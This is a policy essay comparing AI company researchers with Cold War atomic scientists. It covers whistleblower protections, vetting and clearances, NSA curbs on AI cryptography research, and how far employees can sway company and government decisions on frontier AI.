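The three could attack OpenAI in public within days of leaving. Two years earlier, that might have cost them a lot of money, because until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. The company backed down after the press reported the terms.

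In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report violations of the law, and most of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

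OpenAI's old terms went further than nuclear secrecy in one respect. The Atomic Energy Commission could have prosecuted Oppenheimer for revealing a bomb design, but it could not take back money he had already earned or make him promise never to criticise the commission. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how far the government can restrict speech, but not what a private company can ask an employee to sign.

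### Whistleblower protection

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has barred employers from punishing whistleblowers who report certain kinds of danger or wrongdoing. The danger has to be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed who is covered, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final text protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an ordinary engineer who discovers a danger may not be protected.

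The three OpenAI researchers probably did the right kind of work to qualify for protection under SB 53. But the law protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, and talking to METR during an investigation does not clearly count as either.

The European Union's protection is broader. Since 2 August 2026 its general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They protect staff, contractors and former employees, and in some cases people who go to the press, for example about an imminent danger to the public. An employer that fires someone who made a protected report must show that it had another reason. The report must concern a breach of the law, but the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most powerful models, so ignoring such a risk may be a breach. These rules probably do not help an employee in San Francisco,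 whose contract is under California law.

The burden of proof matters because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies this, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

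Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect private employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. This standard already protects federal employees. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed versions of the defence bill, but the full Senate had not (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI bills, both on safety (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

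Grassley's bill would help most in cases like the Hugging Face break-in. Sayidali and colleagues point out that an employee who had foreseen the break-in and warned the government might have had no federal protection. In 1978, Congress began protecting employees in the nuclear power industry who report safety problems, and it later extended this protection to contractors at the weapons laboratories. That came much too late for Oppenheimer, but an engineer at Los Alamos today has a clearer federal right to report a safety hazard than a researcher at OpenAI does.

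### Are the clearance rules for AI weaker?

As is often claimed, American law sets weaker clearance rules for AI than it did for Cold War nuclear research. It requires no clearance to train a frontier model, whereas a bomb designer at Livermore could not start work without a government background investigation. In 1949 Congress even made the FBI investigate students who held Atomic Energy Commission fellowships, including those whose research was not secret.

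Working for a private company doesn't always spare an AI researcher from clearances and secrecy. Staff who work on classified projects for the Pentagon or the NSA need clearances like anyone else. The government's new tests of AI hacking ability are also classified, so a researcher without a clearance may not be able to learn how their own company's model did. The companies are increasingly vetting people themselves, too.

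OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and former NSA director Paul Nakasone sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building where the superintelligence team works.

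The companies have good reasons to vet and monitor their staff. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities have applied for its jobs and that it expects more to do so. It also warned that foreign states or competitors could pressure employees after they join. But monitoring that catches spies can also catch whistleblowers, because a record of who copied a document does not show why. A company that vets its own staff also has no duty to publish its standards or offer a hearing, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission gave even Oppenheimer a hearing.

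A physicist who failed the government's vetting could not work on weapons at all, while an AI researcher who fails one company's vetting can apply to another. The claim therefore holds, but more because several companies hire AI researchers than because any one company's vetting is lenient.

### Foreign-born researchers

Vetting is most contentious for people born abroad, and American AI depends on them. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. A ban based on nationality would remove many people whom companies could not quickly replace.

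*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that companies can vet people according to the risk each one poses and still recruit the world's best researchers. The Manhattan Project offers some support, because a strict nationality rule would have excluded Enrico Fermi. He was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, a year after Italy and the United States went to war.

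A ban based on nationality would have kept out Klaus Fuchs as well. Fuchs was a refugee with a Communist past whom the British had cleared, and the Americans accepted that clearance. Individual vetting failed in his case, though a better investigation might have caught him. But nationality is a poor guide to spying, since the Soviet Union also had American-born sources at Los Alamos, including the physicist Theodore Hall. On this evidence, Khawam and Schnabel's approach seems better than a ban, provided somebody does the checking properly. Companies can check a person's employment history, but only a government has intelligence files, so serious vetting would probably have to involve the government.

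### The NSA and AI cryptography

The state may soon come in anyway. Cryptography is the mathematics of codes, which protect bank transfers, private messages and much else. On 6 December 2026 Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules for AI companies that use their models to find weaknesses in it. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the report, attributes it to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. The proposals include

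- government clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography research
- a first look for the NSA at any significant code-breaking result
- limits on customers' ability to use commercial models to find such weaknesses.

The sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused this research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The day before the report, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's proposals would become formal rules, or who would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for private employees who work on its own secret projects, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. A formal requirement would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the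 government tried and eventually failed to control the export of strong encryption, as *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) also notes.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who may see such work. Much of the industry disagrees, as do many independent experts, who say controls on research would harm national security, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026). The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." A Reuters source said some non-American cryptographers could find their own results classified and lose the right to read them. The Restricted Data rules could have the same effect on a physicist without a clearance.

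### The dispute of 1977 to 1981

The NSA has been through something similar. Until the mid-1970s it had little competition in American cryptography. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical way to do it, now known as RSA.

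In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that presenting cryptography research at international meetings might break arms export law. Stanford's lawyer said the university would defend the cryptographer Martin Hellman but could not promise to defend his students, so Hellman presented their papers for them at a conference that October. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found no evidence that the NSA had told Meyer to write the letter.

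In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, was trying to patent. He could have gone to prison for two years for talking about it. The university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within months. That year Justice Department lawyers concluded that requiring scientists to get a licence before publishing cryptographic research would be unconstitutional.

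The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried negotiation. In February 1981 a group of mostly academics recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part and others did not. Cryptography grew into a large, open academic field.

The professors did well partly because they owned their ideas, needed little equipment and could go to the press. Researchers at AI companies have none of these advantages. Their employers own the results and the models, so the NSA could stop much of the work by asking three companies. An employee who published despite the pause would break their contract, and the First Amendment is no defence against an employer. There is also no formal order for anyone to challenge in court, because the NSA only made a polite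 request, which has been much more effective than Meyer's threat.

The agency also has a stronger case than it had in 1977. The academics were mostly inventing new codes, whereas AI models are finding flaws in codes that people already use and that will take years to replace. Security researchers routinely keep a flaw secret until users have had time to fix it. That is a good argument for delaying publication, but a weaker one for stopping the research, since the companies can't warn anyone about flaws they haven't looked for. One of Reuters's sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and Anthropic's pause had already lasted nearly two months. Giving the NSA a first look also has a drawback, because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and may sometimes prefer exploiting a flaw to seeing it fixed.

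Clearances would also give the government power over where researchers can work. Today, a cryptographer fired by Google can go to Anthropic. If both jobs required a clearance, the government could shut that person out of both, as it shut Oppenheimer out of nuclear policy. After *Egan*, a court would probably decline to review whether the government had a good reason.

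## Whether scientists can change decisions

President Truman rejected the advice of J. Robert Oppenheimer's committee against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, almost four years before Oppenheimer lost his clearance. Oppenheimer had access, the chance to put advice before the people who decide, but he lacked influence, which means changing a decision that would not have changed without the scientists. People who expect AI researchers to have more influence usually point to their leverage, the power to create problems for a decision-maker who ignores them, for example by leaving.

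### The pessimistic lesson

In a case study for the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis concluded from the atomic scientists' record that expertise, prestige, good arguments and access are not enough to influence decisions reliably. *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* (Langosco, 2022) quotes them as saying that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision ...".

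The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had all four. In 1944 he tried to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union that the bomb project existed, hoping this would make a later agreement easier. Churchill was hostile from the start. Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed and that Churchill would probably come round. But a month later the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park and secretly agreed to tell nobody, keep developing the weapons after the war and put Bohr under surveillance.

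In the spring of 1945, Leo Szilard got an appointment at the White House through old associates of President Truman in Kansas City. The White House sent him on to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan and proposed that scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes recalled that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression, according to Lerangis's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (Palladium, 2021).

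Langosco accepts a weak version of the thesis, that people need a good understanding of an institution to influence it, but is not fully convinced by the strong version. One of Lerangis's own examples counts against the strong version. Vannevar Bush, an engineer, clearly influenced two decisions that he did not make himself. In 1940 he got Roosevelt to approve a new wartime research body in under ten minutes, and a year later he needed one meeting to get approval and secret money for a much larger bomb programme.

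Lerangis explains Bush's success by his knowledge of Washington, his ready-made team of administrators and his willingness to leave policy to politicians and generals. Szilard could get colleagues to sign things but had no organisation behind him. This explanation is probably right but incomplete, because Bush was also offering something that a President preparing for war wanted. A commenter on Langosco's post similarly argues that the scientists behind later successes, such as the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, were no more influential than Bohr, but governments' interests happened to be closer to their conclusions.

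### Four attempts to change policy

Bohr and Szilard were acting more or less alone. Four larger or more official efforts are a better test of what scientists can do.

| Attempt | What the scientists asked for | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, June 1945 | A demonstration of the bomb in an uninhabited place before any use in war | Truman, advised by a small committee | No change |
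| Szilard's petition, July 1945 | No use against Japan unless it had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them | Truman, who probably never saw the petition | No change |
| Campaign against the May-Johnson bill, 1945–46 | Civilian control of atomic energy and less secrecy | Congress and Truman | Civilian control, but strict secrecy |
| Advisers' report, October 1949 | No crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb | Truman | Truman ordered the work to go ahead |

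James Franck, who chaired the group behind the Franck Report, had served in the German unit that first used chlorine gas in the First World War, and came to regret it, according to The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*. His group finished its report on 11 June 1945. Ten days earlier, the committee advising on the bomb had already recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The committee's own panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, considered a demonstration but could not think of one likely to end the war. Wellerstein's account suggests that secrecy kept Franck's group away from the decision, but the scientists with access gave the opposite advice.

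Szilard's petition did even worse. He finished a first version on 4 July and a milder one on 17 July, the day after the first bomb test, and 70 people at the Chicago laboratory signed the second. It went up through the army to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and held it until 1 August, when Truman was still abroad. Mitchell (2025) writes in *The Man Who Tried To Halt the Atomic Bombings* that Groves stopped it. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves then looked for a way to punish Szilard, and wrote to Churchill's scientific adviser to find out whether Szilard had given secrets to the British.

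Even if Truman had read the petition, he could have found many scientists who disagreed with it. In a poll of 150 people at the Chicago laboratory that July, 46 percent wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance for Japan to surrender, and 15 percent wanted the armed forces to use the bomb however they thought most effective. Another 26 percent wanted a demonstration in the United States, with Japanese representatives present, before any full use. Only 13 percent opposed military use altogether, and most of those still wanted a public demonstration.

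### The campaign of 1945 and 1946

The atomic scientists' one real success came a few months later. In October 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill, drafted by the War Department, that would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission on which military officers could serve. Scientists who breached security would have faced long prison terms. May's committee held a single day of hearings and tried to move the bill quickly.

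Scientists at the Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos laboratories organised against the bill. They formed associations, gave lectures, wrote articles and visited members of Congress, many of whom had never met a physicist. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, some of the best-connected people in the field, initially supported the bill. May reopened his hearings for one more day, and Szilard testified. Truman's support weakened. Senator Brien McMahon, who had become chairman of a new Senate committee on atomic energy, hired the physicist Edward Condon as an adviser and introduced a rival bill in December. A version of McMahon's bill became the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946.

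The scientists got a full-time civilian commission and kept military officers off it, but they lost much of the rest of what they wanted. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while the Senate was considering the bill, and Congress added the Restricted Data rules. It also added a Military Liaison Committee, which came to dominate weapons policy, according to The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians*. The scientists had hoped that civilian control would reassure other governments and help bring about international control, but no agreement followed.

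Some of this might have happened without the scientists. Truman's budget officials independently objected that the May-Johnson bill gave the President too little power over the commission. But if May had pushed the bill through in October, those officials would have had little time to object. I think the scientists caused the delay that led to much of the result.

The campaign worked under conditions the Chicago scientists lacked in the summer of 1945. Hiroshima had made the bomb public, so scientists could argue about it in newspapers. Congress would make the decision, and its members knew little about the subject and needed someone to explain it. Officials also disagreed among themselves, so the scientists had allies inside the government. Agreeing with the scientists also didn't require anyone to give up the bomb.

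### The hydrogen bomb

Scientists had their best access to decision-makers in 1949. After the Soviet nuclear test that August, the Atomic Energy Commission asked Oppenheimer's committee whether to respond with a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present said no. Six wanted the United States never to build one, because its power had no obvious limit and its main use would be to kill civilians. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to promise this only if the Soviet Union did too.

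Three of the five commissioners broadly agreed with the committee. The military chiefs, Senator McMahon and several prominent physicists, including Edward Teller and Lawrence, disagreed. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, drawing on a book by Robert Gilpin, calls the dispute the first major schism among the scientists. On 31 January 1950 three senior officials took the question to Truman, who asked whether the Soviets could build such a bomb. They said yes, and the meeting ended after about seven minutes.

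The campaigners of 1946 did change something, so Burja and Lerangis's thesis is false if it means that outsiders never do. The weaker claim that outsiders don't "reliably" change decisions fits the record better. Only one of the four efforts succeeded, and only partly. The committee with the most official standing failed as completely as the petitioners. Access seems to have mattered less than whether the question was still open, whether scientists broadly agreed, and whether someone powerful already wanted the same thing.

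### Why AI researchers might do better

None of the four efforts involved a serious threat to stop work. AI researchers could make one, and the case that they have more power than the atomic scientists depends on five premises:

1. Companies need a small group of researchers whose skills are scarce.
2. Those researchers can afford to leave.
3. Enough of them want the same thing.
4. Their employer would rather give in than lose them.
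5. A change by one company matters even if its rivals carry on.

In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports hearing much of this argument from people in the industry. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

A simple inequality shows how the premises fit together. A company that cares only about its own interests should give in when

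*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that staff will leave if it refuses, *L* is what their departure would cost, and *C* is the cost of doing what they ask. Scarce skills raise *L*. Good outside offers and broad agreement among staff raise *p*. But *C* depends on the demand, so researchers who can easily get their company to change a contract may be unable to get it to delay a model.

High pay and frequent moves between companies are good evidence for the first two premises. The most dramatic test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft promised a job to anyone who left. Within five days the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain had ended the crisis.

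That episode shows how strong a threat to leave can be, but the employees used it to bring back their boss, which investors also wanted. Many employees had shares whose value depended on his return. A threat to leave over safety would put that money at risk, and no AI company has faced such a threat from most of its staff.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Researchers do seem to agree about some things. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It started with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. Korbak and colleagues recall that the word "pacing" came from Jasmine Wang, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that October.

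*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), whose signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, argues that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Governments and companies may therefore need a way to slow progress, and none exists yet.

This is an impressive level of agreement among competitors' employees, but the statement is modest. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now, demand anything of the companies, or say what they would do if the government ignored them. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so it is not evidence that employees can overrule their employers. Even so, only 394 OpenAI employees signed, about a tenth of the company's workforce in 2025. Presumably fewer would have signed a call for an immediate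 pause.

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a more realistic reason for signing the statement, saying it helps establish common knowledge. People who privately want a slowdown may keep quiet if they think they are alone. A public list lets them see how many colleagues share the concern, which makes it easier to organise a later, riskier demand. Szilard's petition, with 70 signatures, could not do this because the army classified it.

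### Letters about the Pentagon

In late February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies not to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. It argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures, and the letter had nearly 900 by 10 March. According to The Decoder, more than 100 AI employees at Google sent a separate letter to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits.

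Altman said at the time that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. But within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, apparently on terms that Anthropic had rejected. A few days later Altman called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy" and said that OpenAI was adding an explicit ban on domestic surveillance (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal.

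Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Google still signed its own agreement in late April, just after more than 600 employees, many of them at DeepMind, had asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". It bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*. The Decoder reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

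Google's staff had more success in 2018, when protests and several resignations helped persuade the company not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Nolan (2026) argues that they have lost power since then. One reason may be that refusing could now do Google more harm, which raises *C* in the inequality. In 2018 the company gave up one contract, whereas in 2026 it faced a government that had just labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

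Employees may have more effect before a company commits to a project. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. The decision drew no public attention until April, and it is unclear how much staff opinion influenced it.

### OpenAI's political money

The best evidence of influence over a company comes from a dispute about election spending. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It opposes candidates who want stricter AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna promised it $50 million and paid half.

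Some OpenAI researchers openly criticised Leading the Future. On 1 June 2026 OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, which said that the Brockmans' donations were personal, that OpenAI had given nothing to any super PAC and that no outside political group spoke for it. Several employees welcomed the statement. One said that they could now show it to congressional staff, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Transformer also objects that the statement left out the role of the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, in setting up the group.

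At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to pay the other $25 million. He said the donations had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to trace the pressure from employees.

OpenAI's positions also changed. In 2025 it supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Fortune (2025). By October 2026 it had backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped bring about the change. The company's spokesperson said that internal debate was good but that what OpenAI saw in its own technology ultimately drove its positions.

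The effect on the election was much smaller than the effect on Brockman. Leading the Future still had $34 million in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm had given it a total of $50 million. Its most prominent target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI bill, had already lost his primary in June. OpenAI employees gave about $220,000 to Bores and two other candidates. According to an Inc. article circulated by the Center for Political Accountability (2026), Guardrails, which employees also funded, had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly a hundredth of what Leading the Future had.

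### What else could explain the changes

Employees were rarely the only people asking companies to change their decisions. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI amends Pentagon deal after backlash over surveillance concerns* (2026) reports that the public was already angry and more users were uninstalling ChatGPT when OpenAI revised its Pentagon contract. A boycott campaign over Brockman's donations, which included $25 million to a group supporting President Trump, claimed 700,000 pledges by June, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). The campaign counted the pledges itself, and some people who pledged may not have cancelled a subscription, but a company would still have reason to take the number seriously.

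OpenAI also had commercial reasons to change. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑* points out that investors in OpenAI's planned share sale will want its safety promises, lobbying and political spending to be consistent. The company endorses regulation while its president funds opponents of it, which is awkward for the sale whatever the researchers think.

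Comparing the episodes helps to separate these explanations:

| Episode | What employees wanted | Who else wanted it | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | An end to the work | Outside academics and campaigners | Did not renew the contract |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Altman's return | Microsoft and other investors | Brought him back |
| OpenAI and the Pentagon, March 2026 | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Many customers | Kept the deal and added limits |
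| Google and the Pentagon, April 2026 | No classified deal | Civil liberties groups | Signed the deal |
| Brockman's donations, 2025–26 | Distance from Leading the Future | Boycotters and supporters of regulation | Disowned the group; Brockman withheld $25 million |

Employees mostly won when the company had little to lose by conceding, or when investors or customers wanted the same thing. They lost at Google in April, when the government was pushing hard for the opposite outcome, which suggests that letters alone are not enough. The campaign of 1946 fits this pattern, since Truman's budget officials also disliked the May-Johnson bill.

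Employees may still matter. OpenAI's late change of position on California's audit bills is some evidence of internal pressure, because few members of the public follow those bills. Researchers can also warn executives early about decisions that will cause trouble, and that influence would leave no public record. But the five episodes were chosen because they made the news, so they cannot show how often employees object without effect. Employees also should not get credit for Anthropic's six-week training delay unless evidence emerges that Amodei would not have ordered it anyway.

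Companies can also make dissent riskier. OpenAI dismissed Wang and two colleagues the day after the New York Times reported Brockman's reversal. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, other employees may have concluded that they could safely say less. By contrast, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

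### When a rival takes the work

Even when employees change a company's decision, the outcome may stay the same. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work that Google gave up in 2018. OpenAI replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon within hours. For military contracts, one company's refusal seems mainly to affect who supplies the model, and perhaps on what terms.

In 1950, Hans Bethe at first declined to work on the hydrogen bomb, but others carried on, and he joined them after the Korean War began. A single physicist could not stop the project, because there were always others who thought it necessary.

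How much this matters depends on the demand. A rival cannot undo a company's decision to secure its own model weights, publish its test results or stop funding a political group. A company that is months ahead can also delay a dangerous capability by holding a model back, but only until the next company catches up. A long slowdown is the hardest thing for employees to get from one company, which is presumably why *Pacing the Frontier* appeals to the government.

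### When the work no longer needs them

The same statement gives a reason to think the researchers' leverage is temporary. If AI systems take over most AI research, a company will lose less when a human researcher leaves, so *L* in the inequality will fall. Staff who see fewer jobs elsewhere may also become less willing to leave, which would lower *p*.

Researchers' leverage may not decline steadily. While AI does most of the work but still needs people to choose directions and catch mistakes, those people could become more valuable than before. Because there would be fewer of them, they could coordinate more easily, but a company could also more easily win them over one by one. Engineers whose work AI already does well would lose their leverage first, and they make up much of the workforce that made the threat to quit OpenAI in November 2023 so effective.

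Leo Szilard's career shows how quickly scientists can lose leverage. In 1940 he had it because he was one of a handful of people who understood chain reactions. He drafted a letter for Albert Einstein warning the White House that Szilard would publish his work on chain reactions in uranium unless the government funded it. The money soon came, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*. By July 1945 the bomb worked and the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its share of the project. Its scientists had time to think about policy largely because the project needed them less. If all 70 signatories of his petition had resigned, the bombs would still have been ready in August.

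Joseph Rotblat, a physicist with the British mission, left Los Alamos late in 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Nobody followed, and the work continued. A mass departure then might have significantly delayed the project, because the design of the plutonium bomb still had serious problems. The scientists had the most leverage before the first test, when most of them still believed in the project or were too busy to question it.

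The advisers had some leverage again in 1950, since nobody yet knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer later said that Secretary of State Dean Acheson urged them not to resign after Truman's decision, which suggests that a public walkout would have embarrassed the government. They stayed, and because Teller and others were eager to do the work, resigning might only have removed the critics from the committee.

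This implies that AI researchers should make any demand backed by the threat of leaving before AI can do their jobs. After that, they can still explain to legislators and the public what happens inside the companies, as long as they can see it. The atomic scientists did the same in 1946, when the government already had its bomb. AI researchers' influence will depend on what the law and their contracts let them say, and on whether listeners believe them.

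### Influence over a company and influence over the state

Curi's sources in Washington complain that AI companies oppose a proposal one month and support it the next. One source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. If that is right, employees who win an argument inside the company can weaken its influence on the government. A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing to the September accord. The anonymous source may simply have preferred OpenAI's old positions.

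A more basic problem in defence is that officials have been happy to use scientists' work without accepting that making it gives scientists a say in its use. When OpenAI proposed its own limits to the Pentagon in February, it wanted researchers with security clearances to track how the military used its models and advise on risks. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) predicted that officials would resist, because they thought Anthropic had already sought too much private influence over government work. Byrnes had objected to Szilard on much the same ground.

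Influence over a company is more useful for changing legislation. State legislators in California or Illinois want to know whether a bill is workable, and OpenAI's support makes it harder for other companies to claim that an audit requirement would ruin them. AI researchers can therefore influence the government through their employers, which atomic scientists could not do because their employers depended on the government they were trying to persuade.

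The route is least useful for getting the tools for slowing AI down that *Pacing the Frontier* calls for, because the September accord doesn't commit the government to building them. Researchers will probably have to persuade officials and legislators directly, including some who resent the companies' changes of position and others who think a slowdown would help China.

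## How patrons and employers shape scientists' judgement

Officials who resent an AI company's changes of position may also suspect that its researchers say whatever suits their employer. Co-optation occurs when dependence on a patron, rather than evidence, changes what scientists say or study. Critics have accused atomic scientists of it because they depended on military funding, and AI researchers because many own shares in their employers. The charge is hard to prove, since an honest person in the same job could hold the same opinion.

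### Four explanations for one opinion

Suppose a researcher publicly supports a pause in AI development, joins a frontier AI company, and two years later argues against a pause. Working with the models may have convinced them that the danger is smaller than they thought. They may have changed their mind before applying, and joined because they agreed with the company. They may still want a pause but have orders not to say so. Or the job may have changed what they find convincing.

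| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Honest persuasion | People who see the same evidence but do not depend on the company change their minds too |
| Self-selection | The person held the view before taking the job |
| Silence under orders | Private opinions differ from public ones, and people speak up once they are free to |
| Co-optation | The change follows the job, and independent people who see the same evidence do not share it |

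The most useful check is to compare people's views before and after hiring with those of similar people who stayed outside. If *H* is the average view of those hired, on some fixed scale, and *N* is the average view of the others, the effect of the job is roughly

(*H* after − *H* before) − (*N* after − *N* before)

This removes any difference that existed before the hiring, as well as the effect of public news, which reaches both groups. It does not remove the effect of evidence that only employees see, so a large result could still mean that this evidence honestly persuaded them. Outside evaluators such as METR could help if a company gave them the same access as employees, because they would see the evidence without owning the shares.

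The disappearance of a topic from a company's research is weaker evidence, because the company may have banned the topic, its staff may have lost interest, or the people who cared about it may have left.

J. Robert Oppenheimer's change of mind about the hydrogen bomb shows how hard it is to separate the explanations, even for a well-documented person. He opposed a crash programme in 1949 but dropped his opposition after Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design in 1951 that looked workable. He later testified that the new design was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it. The design resolved his technical doubts, but his committee had also objected that the bomb's main use would be to kill civilians, and that had not changed. Evidence can therefore explain only part of his change of mind. The rest could be resignation to a decision already made, a physicist's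 love of a clever idea, or the wish to remain a trusted adviser.

### How the Cold War state drew scientists in

The most obvious pressure was research funding. By a widely cited estimate, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied 96 percent of the federal money spent on physical science at universities in 1949. Most grants came with no instructions about what to think, but a professor who needed another grant could choose a question that also interested the Navy.

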